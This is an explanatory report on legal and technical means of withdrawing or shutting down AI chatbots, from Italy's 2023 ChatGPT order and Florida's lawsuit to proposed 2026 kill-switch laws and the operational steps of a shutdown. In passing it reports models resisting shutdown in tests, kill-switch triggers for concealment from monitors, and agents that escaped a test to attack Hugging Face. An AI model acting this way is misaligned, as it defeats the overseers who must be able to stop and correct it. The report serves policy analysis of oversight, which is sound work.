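In 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, made ChatGPT unavailable throughout the country using the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, rather than a law about AI. Article 58 of the GDPR lets a national authority limit or ban a company's use of personal data. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so a ban on processing amounts to a ban on the service.

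The Garante issued its order on 30 March 2023, with immediate effect. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about real people and did not check users' ages, though OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13. Ten days earlier, a fault had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details.

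OpenAI geoblocked Italy the next day and offered refunds to paying customers. In April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used data, let people object to that use, let them correct or delete false information, and ask users their ages. It also had to plan a proper age check and run a public information campaign. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, about four weeks after the block. OpenAI did not have to retrain the model, which had kept running outside Italy.

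The penalty came much later, in December 2024, when the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later. Because a withdrawal order takes effect long before a court rules, a company can lose weeks of service even if it eventually wins its case.

The Garante had less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became popular in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the two companies behind the chatbot what data they collected and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this answer completely inadequate and, on 30 January, ordered them to stop processing Italians' data.

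By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had installed it or used the website could often still reach the service. OpenAI had blocked users in Italy itself, which is far more effective than removing an app from stores. A fine is also much harder to collect from a company with no staff or bank account in Europe.

DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea. After the country's privacy regulator raised concerns, the company suspended new downloads there in February 2025, but people who already had the app could keep using it. In the AI Act's terms, this was close to a withdrawal without a recall. Downloads resumed in late April.

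Italy could now repeat its 2023 order against ChatGPT on its own only in an emergency. In 2023 OpenAI had no office in the EU, so any national data-protection authority could act against it. Since February 2024 an Irish subsidiary has provided ChatGPT to Europeans, and Ireland's data-protection authority takes the lead. Article 66 of the GDPR still allows another country's authority to take emergency measures, but only on its own territory and for no more than three months, which would have been long enough to cover the whole Italian episode of 2023.

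### National blocking orders

Many governments can order internet companies to block a website without the help of the company that runs it. Indonesia and Malaysia used this power in January 2026 against Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, after people had been using it to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexual images.

Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on 10 January under a 2020 regulation that forbids online services from carrying or spreading prohibited content. Malaysia followed on 11 January. Its regulator had sent notices to xAI and to X, Musk's social network, on 3 and 8 January, and thought their replies relied too much on users reporting abuse after it had happened.

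A block of this kind usually works through the domain name system, the internet's address book. When someone types in the chatbot's address, the internet provider doesn't look it up. The model and the company's servers keep running, and users can get round the block by changing a setting or using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Grok was also available inside X, and to block an assistant built into a popular social network, a country may have to block the network too.

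Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after X added safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, on condition that X kept its promises. A company can challenge such blocks in the national courts, but both ended sooner than a court would normally rule. Both countries wanted xAI to change one feature and were not trying to stop people from using chatbots in general. Blocking the whole product was the quickest way to pressure xAI.

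### American export controls

The US Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. It can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect. It did this to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022 and again in 2025. The US government also issued an export-control order in the AI industry in June 2026.

Export controls fit model weights well, because a file of weights can cross a border, but they fit hosted chatbots less well. Someone in Paris who asks ChatGPT a question receives only the answer, and the department's older guidance on cloud computing generally treated remote use of software as a service, not an export.

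These export controls can affect people inside the United States, although their purpose is not to protect American consumers. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in Texas can count as exporting it to that person's country. A provider that could not tell citizens from foreigners might have to close a controlled model to everyone.

Companies have little chance of quickly reversing an export-control decision in court, because Congress exempted most of these decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. That leaves mainly constitutional claims and claims that the department exceeded its authority. A company is more likely to negotiate or apply for a licence.

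### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, has made several companies destroy models. It relies mostly on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. It reasons that a company that obtained data improperly should not keep what it built with that data.

In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, whose photo app had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the resulting models and the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to delete algorithms it had built with children's data. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on facial recognition in its shops and had to delete the models it had developed from customers' images.

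All of these were narrow systems. The same order against a general-purpose model would be far more drastic. Data from millions of sources affects all the weights together, and nobody can reliably remove everything a model learned from one source. The provider might have to destroy the weights and train again without the disputed data. Every chatbot and business tool that used the model would need a different model. None of the other powers described here is meant to destroy a model permanently.

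The FTC route is also one of the slowest. Rite Aid stopped using facial recognition in 2020 but didn't settle with the FTC until more than three years later. A company that won't settle can have a hearing within the agency and then appeal to a federal court. The FTC's leaders must also want to bring the case, and recently they have been wary of restricting AI. In December 2025 they cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because they thought the order burdened innovation.

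### Florida's case against OpenAI

American states have their own consumer-protection laws, and Florida is using one to seek the broadest court order yet against ChatGPT. On 1 June 2026, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in Highlands County. He called it the first such lawsuit by a state, according to Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). The complaint makes ten claims against five OpenAI companies and Altman personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

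Some of these claims are about negligence, defective products and public nuisance. The consumer-law claims rest on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's office argues that OpenAI:

- acted unfairly, by offering a dangerous product without adequate safety tests, age checks or warnings;
- acted unconscionably, by giving users, including children, take-it-or-leave-it terms that they had no real chance to understand;
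- deceived people, by calling ChatGPT safe and reliable and by letting it talk as though it were human;
- broke a federal privacy law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, by collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

The state is seeking a court order, damages and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The total penalty would depend on what the court counts as one violation. If it counted one for each of 100,000 children (a hypothetical number), the maximum would be $1 billion. A penalty that large could lead a company to withdraw from a state even if no court ordered it to.

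OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge in Fort Pierce sent it back to state court. The ruling decided only where the case would be heard. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on 10 September that the judge found no federal jurisdiction over state consumer claims that rely on a breach of federal law. The judge also rejected "complete preemption", a rare doctrine that turns a state claim into a federal one when Congress has taken over the whole subject.

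On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, which would bind OpenAI while the lawsuit continues. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), he wants the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. He also wants OpenAI to stop collecting young children's data without consent and stop misrepresenting how safe and accurate ChatGPT is. ChatGPT would have to stop using human-like language, such as "I", and stop prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

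To justify this, the motion cites the attack on Hugging Face, attempts to hack American government websites and other incidents with OpenAI's agents. It also argues that the companies "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" by calling for regulation themselves.

The motion would not switch off ChatGPT for adults, though it might sound rather different. According to The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026), the motion would allow existing models to stay active. It would restrict research, withdraw the product from one age group, and add some rules on design and advertising.

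The scope of the limit on new models is less clear. The Blaze describes a ban on releasing them in Florida, while Stan describes a ban on developing them. OpenAI could obey a ban on release by geoblocking its new models in Florida. A ban on development would affect researchers in California, and OpenAI would surely argue that one state has no right to regulate research in another.

In *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*, Scribner (2026) called a statewide shutdown an extreme scenario. An injunction could still lead OpenAI to change ChatGPT nationwide, change it only in Florida or stop offering some services there. OpenAI would have to weigh the cost of a Florida version against the value of its Florida customers.

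To get a temporary injunction, Florida normally has to show that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause harm that money can't repair. The court also considers the public interest. Florida needs to prove a different danger for each part of the order. The attacks by OpenAI's agents support the request to limit new models, but they have very little bearing on whether a 15-year-old should use ChatGPT for homework. Evidence about self-harm supports restricting minors' use of ChatGPT but does little to justify limits on new models.

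OpenAI might respond to Florida's claims as it did to three lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. In October it asked a federal court to dismiss those lawsuits, arguing that ChatGPT is not a "product" (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). That argument could defeat Florida's defective-product claims, but it would do little against the consumer-law claims, because the state's statute covers services as well as goods.

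OpenAI has also said it wants to work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. It has a point, since a Florida teenager would still be able to use Gemini or Claude if an order applied only to OpenAI.

Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the motion as under deliberation. Courts can move much faster when the request is small. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April, a week after a woman sued, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep her former boyfriend's account locked until early May. She claimed that he had used ChatGPT to harass her and that she was in immediate danger. An order affecting every child in Florida and every new OpenAI model is much harder to grant in a week,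 because locking one account poses little risk to anyone else.

### Free speech and other limits on the states

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents states from restricting speech without good reason. If a law singles out speech for its subject or message, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. If it restricts speech for some other reason, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to have an important purpose and to burden not much more speech than it needs to.

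On 14 October 2026, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, let Florida enforce HB3, its 2024 ban on social media accounts for children under 14. The law also requires a parent's consent at 14 or 15, according to CBS News' *Appeals court lets Florida enforce social media ban for kids under 14*. Two industry groups had sued, and a lower court had blocked the law in 2025.

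The three judges agreed that Florida's HB3 affects free speech but found it probably constitutional. The law applies regardless of what people post. In Judge Kevin Newsom's words, "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected by HB3" (The Straits Times, *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media*). The court therefore used intermediate scrutiny. It thought HB3 narrow enough because the law varies with age, limits accounts more than access, and covers only platforms that children use heavily and that have addictive features (WLRN, *A federal appeals court upholds Florida's social media law*, 2026).

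The ruling was preliminary, and the case now goes back to the lower court in Tallahassee. Biometric Update's *Florida can continue to enforce age-based restrictions on social media* reports that the judges limited their decision to HB3 "as applied to CCIA's members". CCIA is one of the groups that sued, and its members include Meta. Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law* reports that the same court has also let Georgia enforce a law requiring social media companies to check ages.

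Florida can use this to support its request to keep minors off ChatGPT. But the request goes further than HB3, because it covers 16- and 17-year-olds and would stop minors from using the chatbot at all. Much of Florida's complaint also concerns what ChatGPT tells people, including advice on eating disorders and violence. OpenAI could argue that the state is objecting to the content of speech, which would call for strict scrutiny.

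The outcome of the request about human-like language is harder to predict. A state can forbid a company to deceive its customers, and Florida argues that ChatGPT's use of "I" is deceptive. But most adults who use ChatGPT know it is a computer program, and telling a company which pronouns its product may use looks a lot like regulating speech.

Courts haven't decided whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In May 2025 the federal judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that they are. The case later settled. OpenAI is raising a First Amendment defence in the Florida State shooting cases, and one victim's widow has asked the court to reject it, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

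OpenAI might compare its choices about what ChatGPT will say with social networks' choices about what to show. In 2024 the Supreme Court strongly suggested that the First Amendment protects social networks' choices. Techdirt's *sb 7072* recounts that dispute, which concerned an earlier Florida law. Users also have a right to receive information, whatever the courts decide about companies' rights.

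A ban on use by adults would be the hardest to defend in court. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept convicted sex offenders off social media, because it cut them off from too much lawful speech. Most ChatGPT users have done nothing wrong and mostly want help with tasks such as writing emails. The TikTok law survived, but it was based on fears about a foreign adversary and allowed the app to keep operating if its owner sold it.

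A state also has to consider federal law. President Trump's order of December 2025 opposed 50 different sets of state rules, but a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Congress can override state laws, and courts can strike them down. The order also told officials not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, so Florida's request about minors is politically safer than its request about new models.

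### China's approval before release

In China, a company needs the state's agreement before it offers a chatbot to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules call this a filing, but the regulator can refuse it or ask for changes, so the process works like licensing. The regulator had accepted 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

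Under a technical standard published in 2024, companies had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions for the review. In a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90% had to be acceptable, and the chatbot had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. Much of the test concerns political content, so a chatbot could fail by giving too much information about politics.

The same rules let the authorities order a company to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. The authorities can also have foreign services blocked. App stores usually cooperate early. For example, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store shortly before the rules took effect.

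A Chinese company can ask for an administrative review or go to court, but in practice it has little reason to fight a regulator whose approval it will need for its next product. Chinese regulators can also refuse a chatbot before the public starts using it, whereas European and American authorities usually have to build a case against one that is already popular.

Their power over Chinese models is much weaker abroad. They could order DeepSeek to close its chatbot, and the company would probably close it everywhere. But DeepSeek has published the weights of several models, and companies in other countries run them on their own servers.

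### The powers compared

| Power | Legal ground | What it reaches | How fast it acts | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Breach of the Act's duties, or a serious risk to the EU | A model in the EU; the chatbot too, if the same company made both | Months at least; refusing leads to a fine | Reply to the Commission's findings, then the EU's Court of Justice |
| Data-protection order | Unlawful use of personal data | A service in one country | The same day, if the provider obeys | National courts, usually while the order is in force |
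| National blocking | Prohibited content | A website or app in one country; the model keeps running | Days | National courts, though the block may end first |
| US export controls | National security and foreign policy | Technology going abroad or to foreign citizens; their reach over hosted chatbots is less clear | At once | Very limited court review; a licence or negotiation |
| FTC deletion order | Unfair or deceptive practices, or misuse of children's data | The weights, and so every product that depends on them | Usually years | A hearing within the agency, then a federal appeals court |
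| State consumer lawsuit | State law on unfair or deceptive practices | What the company offers in that state, and perhaps its research elsewhere | Days for one account; months or longer for a broad order | State appeals, free-speech claims and federal law |
| Chinese release approval | Security assessment and content rules | Any public chatbot in China, before or after release | Before release, or as soon as a suspension order arrives | Administrative review or the courts, with little chance in practice |

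## Emergency shutdown powers proposed in 2026

Legislators did not design any of those laws for an AI system that is already doing damage. In the second half of 2026, American politicians proposed several new powers for that situation. The press usually calls these powers "kill switches".

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that refineries and chemical plants have emergency systems that halt a process when conditions become dangerous. The plant can restart once engineers have fixed the fault. An emergency shutdown of AI similarly stops the particular system involved in an incident, and it should end when the danger has passed. Sutcliffe's recall of ChatGPT and its competitors would need no incident and could last for years.

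An emergency shutdown and a lasting withdrawal also call for different evidence. In an emergency, officials may have only a few hours and an incomplete account of what went wrong, so they need an order they can easily reverse. Before a lasting withdrawal, there is time for hearings, studies and a court case.

What needs to be shut off depends on the incident. If Large, the bigger of Larkspur's two models, started breaking into other companies' computers, Larkspur would have to stop the model everywhere, not just close Lark. But if one criminal were using Lark to attack a bank, blocking a single account might be enough.

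### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026. The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or stop an AI system after a "covered incident". That means any of the following:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
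- behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system's concealment of an ability, intention or action from whatever monitors it or shuts it down;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, describes a shutdown power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. Advanced models have already resisted shutdown in controlled tests, but the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a system misbehave).

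The secretary would act through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency and would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, neither of whom could veto the order.

The bill covers a system only if developing it took more than $100 million of computing power, at American cloud prices, and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Larkspur earns $35 million a year, so it would be exempt however dangerous Large became. The secretary would have to update these definitions every year.

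An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. It could suspend one account or one kind of use, cut off all users, stop the model from answering, or shut the system down. When writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

Unlike an FTC deletion order, an emergency order would require the company to preserve the model's weights, so the model could be restored. However, the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one, so a shutdown could last much longer than the emergency. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company would have 60 days from the order to challenge it in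 the federal appeals court in Washington, but the court would have no deadline for ruling.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. If ChatGPT's subscriptions bring in $12 billion a year, as in the earlier illustration, or about $33 million a day, the fine alone might not be enough to make the company comply. The attorney general could also ask a federal court to intervene, and a company would find a judge's order much harder to ignore.

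Companies would have to keep a working switch, but the bill does not require regular drills, and the government would have to check compliance only after using the power. The rules requiring a switch are due 90 days after the bill becomes law and the voluntary standards for shutting a system down are due after 180 days, so companies might have to build the switch before seeing those standards.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the newly elected members took their seats in January. He will join the House Democratic leadership that month, so he would be well placed to try again if the bill did not pass.

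The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which its supporters cite as the reason to pass it. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents got out, but it would be bad to have to rely on that argument during an emergency. The bill's print date is 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, which may explain the gap.

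### Two other federal bills

The AI Emergency Button Act, from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to have a kill switch, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The developer would decide when to use it, so courts would have no government shutdown order to review. Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, has introduced a kill-switch bill in the House.

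On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. He wanted a bipartisan committee to study the dangers first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Kennedy conceded the bill was imperfect but called it necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

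Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill is mainly about audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Stopping development restricts research, but a dangerous model already on sale could keep running.

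The FRONTIER Act could also interfere with California's proposed shutdown power, which would rely on audits and incident reports. As introduced, the act would bar states from adding new duties on either. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep rules more protective than the federal ones, but no new bill text had appeared a week later.

### California's recommendations

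Before he proposed a kill switch, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. The bill was aimed largely at models costing more than $100 million, and Newsom argued that this focus could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. PYMNTS's *California Governor Blocks AI Safety Bill, Calls for More Targeted Approach* lists Scott Aaronson among the bill's supporters. He had argued against withdrawing ChatGPT the year before, but the two positions are compatible, since someone can want chatbots to stay available and still want a way to stop one in an emergency.

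On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend new safety laws by 16 November, including a way to require a kill switch. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) called the order a "change of tune" and linked it to public alarm over attacks by AI agents. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reported that the order did not itself require companies to install anything.

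In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026), the Governor of California proposed that companies develop verified plans for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

The developer would have the first chance to contain the danger. The state would step in if the company refused to act (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*) or was unable to (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate what had happened (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

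California's testing plan, which goes further than Lieu's, would require large developers to demonstrate that they could shut down their models. A report in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan adds that companies would have to prepare the shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, and that independent specialists would test the procedures periodically. The value of these tests would depend on the testers' independence. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The report therefore suggests that state officials might assign the auditors.

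| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident that has already happened | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing human control |
| Who decides | The secretary of homeland security | The developer first, then state officials |
| Who is covered | Companies above the $100 million and $500 million thresholds | Large developers of advanced models |
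| Steps | From suspending one account to a full shutdown | Restricting access, disabling agents or stopping training, with a full shutdown as a last resort |
| Court review | Federal appeals court; no automatic pause | State order applies at once; the developer can ask a court to suspend it |
| When the order ends | No rule | When the immediate danger has passed |
| Testing | The company keeps a working switch; checks follow an order | The company demonstrates its switch; independent experts test it periodically |
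| Status in late November 2026 | In a House committee | Not binding; the governor's office had drafted a bill |

Newsom said on 23 November that he wanted the legislature to pass the bill within 30 days, before he left office. Legislators were not due back until 7 December, which would leave them about two weeks to pass it. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law", so the idea will probably survive even if the legislature misses Newsom's deadline.

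The two plans differ most in timing. Lieu's bill would let the government act only after something had gone wrong, though the incident could be minor. California could act before anyone was hurt, if officials had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or saw a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. State law currently defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in theft or damage. A model caught hiding its abilities from its monitors would clearly meet the federal test, but California officials would have to show that the hiding created a serious risk of losing control.

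### Who should hold the switch

Lieu's bill would give the shutdown power to the Trump administration, as The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* pointed out. A president who disliked a chatbot's answers about him could press the secretary to find an incident. The secretary could easily find one, because a loss-of-control scenario doesn't require victims, and almost any large model sometimes does things its developer did not intend. A court might eventually cancel the order, but the threat of a week offline alone could make a company change its chatbot's answers. The bill does require a report to Congress, which would make abuse harder to hide.

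A government can also fail to use a shutdown power when it should. Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and he declined to enforce the TikTok law. Officials who have spent years promoting AI may be slow to admit that a leading American model is out of control.

Kennedy's bill would ensure that a shutdown switch exists but would do nothing to ensure that anyone uses it. Companies know their own systems best and can act fastest, but a company that shuts down its best model loses revenue and may provide evidence for lawsuits against it.

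But the argument against trusting companies is weaker for emergencies than for lasting withdrawals. In the example of Larkspur and Fenwick, closing one chatbot badly hurt its owner because the whole industry had caused the trouble and most users moved to the competitor. When one company's model is attacking banks, that company gets much of the blame, and it may lose few customers if it stops the model for a few days. In 2026, several companies paused some of their work without being ordered to.

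California's plan sensibly lets the company act first, with the state as a backup. That only works if the state finds out in time, so the report proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe. Lieu's bill would give companies 15 days, by which time the emergency could be over or much worse.

### Whether the switch would work

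Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill is clear about who would use it but much less clear about when a shutdown would be justified. An official would have to decide, for example, whether a model had concealed an "intention", and experts disagree about whether models have intentions at all.

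The developer may also be unable to stop the system on its own. Feldgoise and colleagues explain that different organisations control the chips, the networks and the software, and each can stop only its own part. Blocking a criminal who uses a commercial chatbot is fairly simple, but stopping an agent that has escaped onto other people's computers may require several organisations to act together, once officials have worked out where it is and whom to call. Lieu's bill directs the order at the company that offers the system, but that company may not control those computers. California's plan handles this better by involving cloud providers in advance, though the report concedes that stopping models already running on independent servers would be difficult.

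A shutdown would also harm everyone who relies on the model. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. Under Lieu's bill they almost certainly would not, because few medical tools earn $500 million a year. But the software could still stop working if the government shut down a model it depended on. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the same concern about businesses. The bill would require the company to notify users as soon as practicable, which might be after their software had stopped.

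Lieu replies that the government already shuts models down, but does it badly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic after officials concluded that the safeguards on its two most powerful models were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. This led the company to take both models offline. Lieu calls such controls "a blunt trade instrument", with no defined thresholds and no options between inaction and a shutdown with worldwide effects. He argues that the government should not be inventing procedures during an emergency.

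He is right that the government needs milder options, but his bill might not have given it any in June. By his own account, officials were worried about what could happen, and his emergency power applies only after something has happened. The bill would also leave export controls in place, so a future administration could still use them. A trigger like California's would come closer to covering the June case if officials had compelling evidence of an imminent attack.

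### A chatbot that works as designed

Suppose a chatbot works as its developer intended, but after ten years most people wish it had never existed. Students have learned less and many adults have become dependent on it, though nobody can point to a single disaster.

Lieu's bill would not apply, because the chatbot has not resisted shutdown, hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own. Even if it had contributed to ten deaths, the bill would not cover it, because the developer intended the behaviour. A company that deliberately made its chatbot hard to stop using would therefore be safer from an emergency order than one whose chatbot became that way by accident.

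The boundary is less clear when a chatbot acts against its developer's instructions. The bill lists this as an example of lost control when it happens in a "high-stakes context". A conversation with a suicidal teenager might qualify if the chatbot encouraged self-harm after its developer had told it not to. Even then, the order would have to be proportionate. Closing the chatbot to every adult would be hard to justify when the developer could block such conversations or keep minors out.

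California's power would probably not apply either, because harm that builds up over ten years is not imminent and the developer still controls the chatbot. According to CalMatters, the report covers only catastrophic risk, not job losses or children's mental health. It argues that a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to test models for other harms later. Such tests could eventually produce evidence for withdrawing a chatbot, but the state would need a different power to order the withdrawal.

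Kennedy's bill would make sure the company had a switch but give it no new reason to shut down a profitable chatbot that was working properly. People who want such a chatbot shut down would have to rely on laws like the one Florida is using against OpenAI, or persuade legislators to pass a new one.

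## How a hosted chatbot is taken offline or rolled back

The provider's own staff usually have to carry out an order, whatever law it is based on. They must work out exactly what the order covers and then cut off all access to it, including access through other companies. Anthropic's staff did this on 12 June 2026, withdrawing the company's two newest models in under five hours.

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts the methods that computer-security teams use when hackers break in. Its plan has four stages: preparing, watching for trouble, acting, and recovering. A company can act by restricting particular users, limiting how often people use the model, removing some of its abilities, forbidding certain uses, or taking it off the market. The paper recommends that developers keep control over access to their models and tell business customers in advance that a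 model might be restricted at short notice.

### The steps

Suppose Larkspur, the invented company behind the chatbot Lark, finds a dangerous fault in Large, the bigger of its two models. To withdraw it, Larkspur would go through these steps:

1. It writes down which models, products, users and places the withdrawal covers. Customers' software may refer to Large by several names, including one that always points to Larkspur's newest model, so the list has to include them all.
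2. It decides how broadly to act, from locking one account to stopping the model everywhere.
3. It contacts any cloud companies that offer Large to their own customers. If it is also closing Lark, it asks Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores.
4. It tells its servers to refuse requests for Large, or to send them to Small, its other model.
5. It deals with customers' accounts, records and refunds.
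6. It decides whether to keep Large's weights.
7. It checks from outside that nobody can still reach Large.
8. It sets out what must change before Large can return, and who will decide.

In an emergency, Larkspur would start refusing requests while it was still calling the cloud companies. Refunds could wait a week, but Larkspur would have to preserve its records right away, because investigators would need them and many computer systems delete old logs automatically.

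Sending requests to another model takes some preparation. Suppose Larkspur has 100 machines. Eighty run Large and answer five requests a second each, and the other 20 run Small and answer 20 requests a second each. Each model can handle 400 requests a second, and at busy times each receives that many. If Larkspur sends all 800 to Small without preparation, half will fail, even though the 80 machines that ran Large are idle. To avoid this, Larkspur must load Small onto 20 of those machines before it moves the requests.

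Some customers may not want the substitute. The tutoring firm that uses Large would probably accept slightly worse answers to keep its lessons running, but a law firm that had spent months testing Large on contracts might prefer an error message to an answer from a model it had never tried. Larkspur can let each customer choose, as long as it asks before an emergency.

When the provider cooperates, app stores matter mainly for refunds. Someone who subscribed to Lark through an iPhone paid Apple, so Apple would handle the refund. If that person paid $120 for a year and Lark closed after three months, a fair refund would be $90. If only Large closed, it would be harder to say what the customer had lost, since Lark would still work.

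### From one account to a whole data centre

In a November 2026 piece for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by the part of the system they act on, from chips and buildings to networks and software. They call the organisation that can operate each switch its "intervention owner". At every level, the owner can act narrowly or broadly. The table below applies this to a chatbot, starting with the narrowest action.

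| What stops | Who can stop it | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| One request or session | The provider, or the company running an agent | Unfinished work, such as half a booking |
| One account | The provider | A mistake locks out an innocent user; a criminal may open another account |
| Traffic from a network address | The provider or a network operator | Everyone who shares the address, such as a school, loses access; a VPN gets round the block |
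| One ability, such as browsing the web | The provider | Honest users lose the ability too, but ordinary conversation continues |
| One business customer's API access | The provider, or the cloud company that sells the access | All of that customer's users lose the tool |
| The chatbot, everywhere or in one country | The provider | All its users there lose it; the API continues |
| One model | The provider and every cloud company that offers it | Every product that uses the model must change models or close |
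| A chip or a group of chips | The data centre's operator | Other work on those chips stops; the model may carry on elsewhere |
| A whole data centre | Its operator, or whoever supplies its power | Unrelated services in the building stop; the model may still carry on elsewhere |

Companies already sell switches for the narrowest levels, such as Agent Kill Switch from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an operator can use it to halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account in an emergency. The switch then blocks the credentials the agent needs, so the agent can still write text but can't, for example, open the customer database.

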